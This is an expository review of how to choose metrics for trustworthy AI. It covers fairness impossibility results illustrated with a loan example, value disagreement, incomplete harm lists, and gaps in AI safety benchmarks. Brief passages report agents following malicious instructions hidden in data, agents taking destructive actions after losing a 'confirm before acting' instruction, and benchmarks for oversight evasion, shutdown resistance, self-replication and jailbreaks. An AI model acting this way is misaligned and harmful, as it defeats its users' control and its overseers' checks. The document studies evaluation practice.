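- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses.
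- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses by mistake.

Any three of these numbers determine the fourth. Among $N$ applicants, $pN$ would default, and the lender refuses $\text{TPR} \cdot pN$ of them. These correct refusals make up a share PPV of all refusals, so the number of mistaken refusals is $\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$ times as large. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ applicants who would repay gives

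$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

The formula follows from counting alone, so it holds for any classifier and for a human loan officer. Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default, and the lender achieves a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
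| Refused among them | 120 | 240 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Refused among them | 30 | 60 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be repayers refused | 3.75% | 10% |

Refused applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and the lender refuses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a creditworthy applicant from group B is almost three times as likely to be refused as one from the other group. Given the two groups' overall default rates, the lender could equalise all three rates only if it never refused a creditworthy applicant.

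The classifier that satisfied equalized odds had the opposite problem. Its error rates were equal in two groups with these default rates, but only 65% of its refusals in group A were correct, compared with 83% in group B.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and TPR, this difference alone would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely as their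 white counterparts to be rated high risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out positive (here, defaulters) have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative (here, repayers) have the same average score in both groups.

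All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate, which for the lender is the default rate.

One reply is that nobody needs exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, note that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. With a small tolerance, they found many models that satisfied three supposedly incompatible criteria at once, even with a moderate difference in base rates. For example, the lender might use a slightly stricter cut-off for group A and a slightly more lenient one for group B:

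| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 159 | 283 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 78% | 82% |
| Share of defaulters refused | 62% | 58% |
| Share of would-be repayers refused | 4.4% | 8.5% |

No gap is now larger than five points. But creditworthy people in group B are still refused nearly twice as often, and separate cut-offs for different groups may be unlawful. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, so the scope for compromise disappears as the tolerated gap shrinks towards zero.

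Whether a gap falls within the tolerance also depends on how it is calculated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can matter. In the lender's first table, the rates of mistaken refusal differ by 6.25 points, which passes a 10-point limit, but one rate is 2.7 times the other. If the lender instead reports approvals of creditworthy applicants, the rates are 96.25% and 90%, and their ratio is 94%, far above the 80% rule of thumb.

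Tolerance has a price, which Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculate for demographic parity and equalized odds. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound is

$$\text{gap in approval rates} + \text{largest gap in error rates} \;\ge\; |p_A - p_B| \cdot (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

The last factor measures how well the decisions separate defaulters from repayers. The classifier with equalized odds refused 75% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, a separation of 65 points, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.65, or 13 points. Its gap in approval rates was exactly 13 points, the smallest possible with that separation. To cut the gap to 5 points and keep equal error rates, the lender would have to reduce the separation from 65 points to 25.

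Another reply is to choose the metric by the harm at stake. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) does this for a bank, starting from the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. It cites simulations in which a bank that aimed for equal approval rates gave disadvantaged borrowers many loans that they could not repay. The defaults often did more harm than the extra loans did good. On this view, the bank should mainly equalise the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. That share is 40% for both groups in the lender's first table, so the lender passes.

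Other researchers have generalised this approach. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the standard metrics treat a favourable decision as equally good for everyone, although a loan is worse for a borrower who will default than for one who will repay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a framework for building fairness criteria from the benefit or harm to each person, with the most popular group metrics as special cases. But some conflicts remain, and *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves new impossibility results for criteria that all start from people's benefit but scale it differently.

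The first argument therefore proves only a narrow impossibility. The lender can calculate all of these metrics but can't demand equality on all of them, so a procedure has to rank them or set tolerances. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp observe that reporting them all doesn't avoid this, because somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable.

### The choice depends on values, and people disagree about them

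Choosing metrics by harm requires judging which harm is worse. A borrower who defaults may lose savings and access to credit for years, while a creditworthy applicant who is refused may lose a house or a business. Data can show how large and common these losses are, but not how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one ruinous loan. Chouldechova argues more generally that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

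People who might be on the receiving end of such decisions don't agree. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight fairness metrics to 18 people with no background in AI and asked which they would use for a credit-rating model. Three metrics dominated the first choices:

- conditional statistical parity,
- counterfactual fairness, under which the decision must stay the same if only a protected characteristic such as gender were different,
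- consistency, under which similar people get similar results.

Demographic parity, the most widely used metric in research, was nobody's first choice. No two people set the same thresholds throughout.

The researchers then had the participants negotiate in three teams. One team voted out the less popular options and split three to three over the last two. It settled on conditional statistical parity as the main test, with counterfactual fairness for anyone who complained. In another team, each member explained their preferences, but nobody changed their mind. The members then tried to vote on a list, but they would accept only a unanimous decision, so the vote failed too and they turned to combining metrics.

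In a second study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 26 people chose which characteristics to protect as well as how to protect them. Together they picked 19 of the 20 characteristics in the data, including whether an applicant had given a telephone number. They used seven different metrics for gender alone. Most of their limits on unfairness were below 6%, stricter than the 10% or 20% common among experts. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session, so the results of a survey of applicants' values may partly depend on when the questions are asked. Four further participants rejected the premise and cared instead about which information the model used. The researchers left them out of the main analysis.

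These samples are too small to show how common each view is among borrowers, but they do show that asking the people affected doesn't produce a single answer. Voting doesn't fully solve the problem either, since by Arrow's theorem every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options has some serious defect.

What counts as trustworthy also depends on who has the power to define it, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* after reviewing 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. For a loan classifier, the lender usually has that power, and it has an obvious interest in a metric that its classifier already passes.

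Because people disagree about values, no procedure can choose the right metrics from technical facts about the system alone. A procedure that also takes values as an input remains possible, and the teams' negotiations are an early example.

### Nobody can verify that the list of harms is complete

If the lender lists ten harms and has valid metrics for nine, it will calculate 90% coverage. If there are five more harms that nobody thought of, the true figure is 60%, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

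This has happened several times. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recall that for years nobody noticed that facial recognition was much less accurate for people with darker skin. In 2019, researchers reported that a healthcare algorithm in use since at least 2013 gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Navigation apps sent drivers through residential streets, which made average journeys longer. An app's developers could have measured each user's journey time perfectly and still missed the harm, because it came from many users following similar advice.

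Smola and Smola prove a precise version of the problem for fairness. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow, $\delta$, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion compares the groups' averages of some quantity, which amounts to measuring $\delta$ along one direction, $v_i$. If all $m$ criteria on a checklist find no difference, then

$$\langle v_i, \delta \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

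But if the groups differ at all, $\delta$ is not zero, and a criterion that measures along $\delta$ itself will find the difference:

$$\left\langle \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\, \delta \right\rangle = \lVert\delta\rVert > 0.$$

The lender's groups A and B might have the same average debt, but group B's debts might vary more. If the lender adds a criterion for variation and the groups pass, they may still differ in how many people have extreme debts. Passing the checklist never proves that the groups' data are the same, however many criteria the lender adds.

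The theorem sets a severe standard because it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, whether or not the lender's decisions depend on it. The undetected part can also shrink quickly as criteria are added. In the COMPAS data, the best two criteria left a difference too small to measure. If an evaluator cares only about a limited family of criteria, a limited number can certify the whole family. For example, ten criteria are enough for all weighted sums of ten characteristics. The theorem covers only comparisons between two groups, while the lender's list also includes leaks, insults and invented reasons, for which no comparable mathematics exists.

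The lender can at least estimate how many harms it has missed. Software engineers sometimes do this for bugs by having two teams inspect the same program separately. Suppose the lender has two teams list harms, and one lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two thirds of what the second team found, so it probably found about two thirds of all the harms. That suggests there are 30 in total, and the teams have missed 5 of them. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all harms are equally easy to think of. Neither is quite true, so the real total is probably higher.

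This limit applies to every safety-critical field, and no future research will remove it. Aviation regulators, for example, certify aircraft against known hazards and investigate accidents to discover others. This argument means that no procedure can certify that a list of harms is complete, but a procedure can still choose metrics for the harms on the list and record when somebody last extended it.

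### The same aspect means different things in different settings

An applicant refused a loan benefits from a faithful explanation. An intrusion detector, a program that watches a computer network for break-ins, may be safer without one, because explanations can show attackers its weaknesses, as *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) warns. Steinle concludes that explainability is desirable only to the extent that a model's surroundings are cooperative. A fidelity score of 0.92 could therefore count in favour of the lender's classifier but against an intrusion detector that sends its explanations to strangers.

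Some metrics matter in one setting and hardly at all in another. Steinle notes that a correct intrusion alarm is useless if it comes too late, whereas a loan applicant will hardly notice whether a decision takes a second or a minute. Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) contrasts intensive care, where doctors need detailed explanations, with spam filters, where few people want any. Ferrario argues that even systems with the same technical function have no universal set of requirements, because what counts as working correctly depends partly on the norms of the place where people use them. For chatbots, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* gives the example of swearing, which may be fine in rap lyrics but not in a lesson for children.

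Fairness can require opposite things within one industry. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe an analysis of insurance by Baumann and Loi. In health insurance, fairness often means that everyone pays the same premium regardless of risk, so an evaluator should measure how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. In car insurance, people who face similar risks share the costs, so charging a riskier driver more can be fair. An insurer that applied the health metric to its car policies would report intended differences in premiums as unfair.

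People inside one organisation differ too. A safety engineer, a data engineer and an AI scientist may each understand "accuracy" differently (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, 2024). *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) found that the same person's priorities can change with the task. In a low-stakes example, people who build generative AI mainly wanted explanations, sources and a statement of confidence, much like everyone else. When they had to choose between systems, the share who picked at least one feature related to governance rose from 56% to 77%, and their interest in explanations fell.

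All this rules out a fixed list of metrics for everyone, but a procedure that takes a description of the setting and returns a list might still be possible. The obstacle is mainly the amount of work. If a setting has five parts (use, users, affected people, environment and rules) and each part can take ten forms, there are 100,000 combinations, too many for anyone to write a list for each. A workable procedure would need rules about single features of a setting, such as "if users may be hostile, test what the explanations reveal". Such rules will fail where two features combine in a way that neither rule anticipates.

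### Systems and their uses change after the choice

Even if the lender chooses its metrics well, they may no longer fit a year later. Suppose a large employer closes and group B's default rate rises from 40% to 60%. If the classifier still refuses 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in that group, the share of its refusals that are correct rises from 80% to 90%, while group A's stays at 80%. The same classifier no longer satisfies predictive parity.

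Ferrario treats such decline as normal and describes trustworthiness as a level that changes over time. In a toy example, the level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. Developers retrain the model to restore the level, but retraining can also change the model's fairness or the quality of its explanations. Interactions like this make repeated measurement necessary.

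A change of use is harder to detect because it may not affect any existing score. If applicants start asking the lender's assistant whether to declare bankruptcy, it could give ruinous advice while its scores for insults and leaks stay the same. Awadid and colleagues say that evaluators can assess a system's qualities only if somebody has defined its intended operating conditions, and that many AI prototypes leave these conditions vague. When the conditions are vague, nobody can tell when the system has moved outside them.

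The argument from change is the weakest of the five against a general procedure, because the procedure can be repeated when something changes. Still, every choice of metrics needs an expiry date or a list of events that prompt a review, such as a new model version or a new kind of request.

### What a general procedure could still do

A procedure can be useful without fitting every system. Doctors, for example, have guidelines for diagnosing chest pain even though they have no universal method of diagnosis. In medical image analysis, the guide *Metrics Reloaded* helps researchers choose suitable metrics based on a description of their problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists several decision diagrams and rules of thumb that help practitioners choose fairness metrics.

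A procedure for choosing metrics can take the answers to questions of value as input rather than settle them, as in the two-step method that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose. First, the evaluator asks what a concept such as fairness is for in the given setting and picks the interpretation that best serves that purpose. Then the evaluator breaks the interpretation into measurable parts and justifies a metric for each, with weights if the metrics have to be combined. One concept may need several metrics. For example, a lottery for jobs would give everyone an equal chance, but most people would also want a fair hiring process to consider merit.

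Two people can follow this method for the lender and reach opposite verdicts. One believes fairness should above all protect the worst-off from ruinous loans, so they compare the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, find 40% in both groups, and judge the system fair. The other believes people who would repay deserve equal treatment, so they compare the rates of mistaken refusals, find 3.75% in one group and 10% in the other, and judge it unfair.

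The method shows where the two people disagree. An applicant can argue with the claim that a bad loan is worse than a wrongful refusal much more easily than with a formula. Still, there is some truth in the objection that the method decides nothing and that the hard part is all in the first step. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that their loan example adopts a Rawlsian interpretation of fairness without arguing that it suits a bank.

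The arguments leave room for a general procedure of the following form, where $P$ is the procedure:

$$(M, T, U) = P(S, W, H_t, B).$$

The procedure's inputs are the setting $S$, a record $W$ of the value choices and who made them, the harms $H_t$ known at time $t$, and a budget $B$. Its outputs are the metric set $M$, the metrics' thresholds $T$, and a list $U$ of known harms that no chosen metric covers. If $W$ contains demands that cannot all be met, such as equal positive predictive value and equal error rates for groups with different default rates, the procedure should return those demands to the people who made them. It should run again whenever $S$, $W$ or $H_t$ changes. Evaluators who enter the same inputs should get the same metrics, so if their metrics differ, they should be able to find the input that caused the difference.

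No one has built a procedure for choosing metrics for AI systems in general, mainly because there is too little evidence about which metrics are valid in which settings. To recommend a bias benchmark for the lender's assistant, for example, the procedure would need evidence that scores on the benchmark predict how the assistant treats real applicants. Nobody has checked this for most benchmarks.

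## What gaps appear when metrics are chosen ad hoc?

Without a general procedure, evaluators tend to choose metrics that they know, that are easy to run, or that competitors report. A lender that chose this way might run a well-known bias benchmark and a toxicity test on its assistant, calculate its classifier's accuracy and demographic parity, and stop there. It could justify each metric and still not know which harms the set would miss. Researchers have looked for such omissions in large collections of published metrics, often by comparing the metrics with a list of risks from laws or company policies.

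### Comparing tests with a list of risks

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 314 narrow risks, grouped into 45 categories, compiled from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, covered 12 of the 45 categories. HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three covered discrimination against people with protected characteristics, or automated decision-making, a category that includes judging whether someone is creditworthy. If the lender ran all three on its assistant, it would still have no results for the two risks closest to its business.

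Zeng and colleagues then produced 5,694 prompts to cover all 314 risks, so their benchmark covers the whole list by construction. Some of the prompts give a model an applicant's income, debts and credit score and ask it to decide on a loan. Most of the 22 models they tested gave a decision without warning against relying on it. The benchmark scores a refusal as the safe answer, which makes sense for a general chatbot that shouldn't approve loans. But this score doesn't measure whether the lender's classifier makes accurate or fair decisions, so a test can match a risk by name without being a valid metric for it in the lender's setting.

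Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison question by question in *Bench-2-CoP*. Their list came from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which names 13 capabilities, such as using tools, and 9 tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model label each one with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand to check the model's labels, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is complete agreement.

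On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the questions concerned hallucination, which is stating false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. (Prandi and colleagues describe these as shares of the relevant questions, but their counts give exactly these figures as shares of all the questions in each benchmark.) The shares for all the categories add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Five categories had no questions at all:

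- evading human oversight,
- self-replication or self-improvement,
- automated AI research,
- collusion with other AI systems,
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems.

These results depend heavily on which benchmarks went into the collection, and most of the six are general tests of knowledge or reasoning.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Share labelled as hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
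| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 77% |
| BBQ | social bias | 58,492 | 7% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 2,500 | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 790 | 93% |

A set of exam questions can't be expected to test whether a model evades human oversight. More specialised tests existed at the time, such as RepliBench, a test of self-replication released in April 2025. Prandi and colleagues include a biosecurity test used by OpenAI and Anthropic in their overview of what companies report, but they left it out of their collection, where they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The study is good evidence that a developer can't demonstrate compliance using only these six benchmarks, but it doesn't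 show that nobody was testing for the missing risks.

The large question counts also overstate coverage. Most of the questions labelled as hallucination are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The MMLU total appears to include almost 100,000 questions that its designers supplied for training, not testing. BBQ provides 96.4% of the questions on bias, but its accuracy score partly reflects reasoning ability.

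Official lists of aspects can have the same kind of gap. The European Defence Agency has published an annex to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) that gives a definition and a "metrics" entry for each of 47 properties. For 15 of them the entry is "None", and these include all five under the heading "Safety Properties". Some other entries offer little more. The one for bias is "Use a statistical approach", and the one for accountability is "See related research". Properties from older branches of engineering tend to fare better. Availability, for example, has an exact formula:

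$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{mean time to failure}}{\text{mean time to failure} + \text{mean time to recovery}}.$$

A system that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 99%.

Something usable may exist even where an entry is "None". For the autonomy of weapons, the annex has no metric but defines five levels, from a human who selects every target to a program that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. An evaluator could use these levels as a metric, because they let the evaluator categorize a system from observations of it. "None" is also more useful than a vague pointer, because it makes clear that a metric is still needed.

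### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, judged 210 AI safety benchmarks by the principles of safety engineering. They coded each benchmark by hand, first by how much people already knew about the risks it tests.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number |
|---|---|
| known risks, with triggers fixed in advance | 170 |
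| new forms of a risk that designers expect | 33 |
| problems that researchers understand but safety tests usually leave out, such as changes in the input data | 5 |
| wholly unforeseen risks | 2 |

A fixed list of jailbreak prompts belongs in the first row. A program that keeps altering prompts until one works belongs in the second row, because its designers expect jailbreaks but don't know what form they will take. For one of the two benchmarks in the last row, researchers had language models write new tests, which revealed kinds of failure nobody had anticipated.

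Fixed tests are easy to repeat, and they let the lender compare this month's assistant with last month's. Nobody has established what share of benchmarks should search for the unexpected, so we can't say that 170 out of 210 is too many. But it is misleading to present a good result on known prompts as evidence of safety in general. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they leave out. And 143 use isolated, single exchanges, so an assistant that at first refuses to help with fraud but helps when the user asks a third time would pass.

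Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) use a pass or failure rate as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled justification for the distinction, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

These numbers are approximate. Deciding whether a reason is "principled" takes judgment, and Yu and colleagues treat the numbers as signs of a trend. The counts also give an obscure benchmark as much weight as one that every developer runs, so they describe what researchers have published better than what companies use.

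### Weighting failures by how often people make the request

A failure rate on a benchmark shows how often a model fails when a tester makes a certain kind of request. It doesn't show how often real users make that request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the two:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence},$$

where prevalence is the share of real requests that belong to the category. They took refusal rates from the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues. The prevalences came from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million real interactions with ChatGPT, in which OpenAI's moderation software classified 5.93% as sexual, 0.79% as violent, 0.14% as hateful and 0.05% as concerning self-harm.

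The main table in Yu and colleagues' paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, but two of its four results are wrong. For violence it gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a prevalence of 0.0079 and a result of about 0.0115. The formula gives

$$(1 - 0.806) \times 0.0079 \approx 0.0015.$$

The paper's appendix reveals the cause. There, 0.806 is the refusal rate for sexual content and 0.848 is the rate for violence. The main table has swapped both the refusal rates and the results of these two categories, while the prevalences are in the right rows, as the figures in *WildChat* confirm. With everything in the right place, the results are:

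| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Expected failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 115 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 12 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 |

The general point still holds after the correction. The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only about four percentage points, but the expected number of failures differs almost tenfold. A reader of the original table would have attributed the larger number to the wrong risk.

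Even the corrected figures are rough. The benchmark's prompts are deliberately harmful, whereas moderation software also flags harmless material, such as a scene from a war novel, so multiplying the two rates assumes that a model responds to both kinds of request in the same way. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the people in *WildChat* may not be typical users.

The lender could do better with its own logs, which show how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose that in tests the assistant helps with 20% of attempts at fraud and invents a reason in 4% of cases where an applicant asks why they were refused. If the logs show that half of all conversations include a question about the reasons for refusal and 1 in 2,000 includes an attempt at fraud, the lender should expect 200 invented reasons and one case of assisted fraud in every 10,000 conversations, even though the failure rate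 in tests was higher for fraud.

Total exposure and individual risk can lead to different conclusions. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model available in ChatGPT and one in Claude both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated that the ChatGPT model's potential harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on several assumptions, including how often teenagers have such conversations. It might help a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing between the two products would care more about the rate, which was the same.

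### What newer tests of agents have filled in

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. These include tests for several risks that no question in Prandi and colleagues' collection covers. Six of the benchmarks mainly concern autonomy and human control, including self-replication and resistance to shutdown. Nine concern interactions among several agents, including collusion.

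Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that does nothing would score perfectly. Another 12 report the two separately, and one tests for over-refusal. Only three combine safety and usefulness in a single metric, as Completion under Policy does. Only two of the 40 weight failures by severity.

No benchmark has robustness as its main subject, although seven touch on it. The agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction to measure whether the agent still completed the task. A safety version would instead measure whether an agent that asks permission before deleting a file still asks when the user rewords the request.

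There is also no benchmark that follows an agent's safety over a long period of use. An agent's working memory holds only a limited amount of text. When it fills up, the software summarises the older messages and may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues report real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, but found no benchmark that tests for this problem.

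The review also has weaknesses. One author decided which risks each benchmark covers, and language models rather than a second person checked the decisions. The review also counts a benchmark as covering a risk if that risk is among the benchmark's stated aims, whether or not its score is valid.

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). The low agreement may be partly due to an error. In their results, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed malicious instructions hidden in data in every test on AgentDojo, one of the four benchmarks, but in none on InjecAgent, which covers the same risk. Li, Fung and colleagues think the vulnerability is genuine, but they calculated the AgentDojo figure as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counts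 successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking is reversed. This should be checked before anyone relies on the result.

### Six kinds of gap

Together, these studies point to six kinds of gap in a metric set. Each has a typical cause, and asking a fairly simple question can often reveal the gap.

| Gap | Typical cause | Question that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | the evaluator starts from the available tests, not from the harms | Which harms on our list have no metric? |
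| Model tested instead of the whole system | a benchmark needs access only to the model | Which parts of the real system were switched off or missing during the test? |
| Averages that hide groups | one number is easier to report, and small groups need extra data | Which group has the worst result, and how many of its members did we test? |
| Missing severity | counting failures is easier than judging them | Would the score change if the mildest failure became the most serious one? |
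| Unmeasured interactions | separate teams look after separate aspects | After the last change, who repeated the tests for the other aspects? |
| No follow-up after release | the evaluation budget ends when the system is approved | What result would make us withdraw the system, and who would see it? |

The categories overlap. The questions can't uncover a harm that nobody has thought of, and they work best for harms that the lender has already listed but its metrics would miss.

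Ad hoc choices of metrics often follow commercial interests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do. Developers can also stop reporting a metric that they have already shown they can measure. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for several early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

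Reuel and colleagues also scored how much detail 186 release reports and 248 later sources gave about seven social impacts, from bias to energy use. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the difference arises because the study selected outside papers that evaluated one of the seven impacts, while a release report scored 0 for every impact it left out. Still, a lender that relies on its supplier's report will probably find many gaps in it, and should look for outside evaluations before assuming no evidence exists.

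Researchers, like businesses, often test the model alone. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, only 25.4% assess the interaction between the user and the output, and 16.2% assess the data. AgentLeak, one of the benchmarks in the review by Li, Fung and colleagues, tests multi-agent systems on 1,000 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. It checks the agents' shared memory and the messages they send each other, as well as the final answer. An audit of the final answers alone would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations. The lender's assistant might likewise give an applicant a discreet reply after sending their whole file to an outside address-checking service.

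A category average can hide differences between groups, even in a test about prejudice. Zeng and colleagues found that models refused requests for hate speech more consistently than any other kind of request. But when they split the category by target, many models often complied with requests for hate speech based on gender, occupation or genetic information, while nearly all refused when the target was age. Suppose the lender tests its assistant with 1,000 applicants and 95% of the explanations are correct. The rate could be 98% for 900 fluent English speakers and 68% for the other 100. If the test included only five people from the second group, the lender could calculate their rate but would learn very little from it, which is why the question in the table also covers group sizes.

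To see how much severity can matter, consider Yu and colleagues' estimate of what copyright failures could cost a medium-sized platform. They multiplied five figures:

- a failure rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests that use a jailbreak,
- a 1% share of such requests among all requests,
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit,
- 3.65 million requests a year,
- a typical award of $31,591.

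The product is about $14,000 a year, or on the order of $10,000. All five figures are rough. The 1%, for instance, is the share of all jailbreak attempts, most of which probably have nothing to do with copyright.

The award figure is also a problem because it is an average on a logarithmic scale. It shows a typical award, not the expected cost, because it gives less weight to the rare awards in the millions. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the estimate rises to roughly $180,000, although the failure rate is still 0.6%. A lender that records only failure rates could therefore badly underestimate its losses, especially if a few serious failures account for most of the cost.

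Few published metrics cover interactions. Only 23 of the 791 measures in Rismani and colleagues' collection (2.9%) relate to more than one ethical principle. But the lender can detect interactions by repeating its ordinary metrics after each change, so this gap is mostly organisational. If the privacy team approves a new training method without telling the people who check for fairness, the lender can miss the resulting harm even if each team has excellent metrics.

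Follow-up after release rarely happens unless someone arranges it. Outside researchers do test models already in use, but Reuel and colleagues found that they concentrate on models from the United States, followed by China, probably because these are the most popular. A lender with a less well-known supplier may get no outside scrutiny. Li, Fung and colleagues also note that nobody has checked agent benchmark results against records of real incidents. The lender can do a small check of this kind itself. If its tests predict 200 invented reasons in every 10,000 conversations, staff can read a random sample of 500 conversations in the first month and expect to find about 10. If they find 40, the test was too easy or real applicants ask different questions, and the lender should correct the test before using it to approve the next version.

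## Which parts of the choice can follow a fixed procedure?

Biomedical image analysis has the most developed procedure for choosing metrics. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) provides a list of questions about a task and flowcharts that lead from the answers to suitable metrics. The framework mostly concerns whether a program's output is correct, which is only one part of trustworthiness, but it gives a good idea of what a fixed procedure can do under favourable conditions.

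### How experts built Metrics Reloaded

Researchers in this field often copied their metrics from earlier papers, including metrics that didn't suit the task. The most popular metric for programs that outline tumours or organs is the Dice score. It compares the set of pixels that the program marked, $A$, with the set that an expert marked, $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

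If a program misses one pixel, it scores 0.999 on a 400-pixel tumour but 0.86 on a four-pixel lesion. An average over many small lesions can therefore depend largely on single-pixel errors, which may be smaller than the disagreement between two experts.

Maier-Hein and colleagues knew of no way to show that one metric set is better than another, so they used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the replies, and answer again. It began in December 2020 with 30 experts and grew to 73, from 18 countries. Over five workshops and nine surveys, the experts collected known failures of metrics and drafted the flowcharts in small groups. They published a draft, and 186 researchers responded to a public survey about it. The responses led them to add a metric from speech recognition and a flowchart for calibration, which they had meant to leave out.

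In the final vote, each of the framework's ten parts needed more than 75% agreement to pass. Nine passed in the first round, each with at most 7% against. The calibration part passed after two revisions, with one expert still against. About two thirds of the experts had a purely technical background and 7% a purely clinical one, so the result is mainly a consensus among technical researchers.

### From a description of the task to metrics

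The user starts by filling in a *problem fingerprint*, a set of yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers about:

- the type of task (labelling a whole image, locating objects, marking pixels, or outlining each object separately),
- what the user cares about, such as exact boundaries, or missed cases more than false alarms,
- the size and shape of the things to find,
- the data, for example whether one class is rare or experts disagree about the right answer,
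- the program's output, such as whether it includes probabilities.

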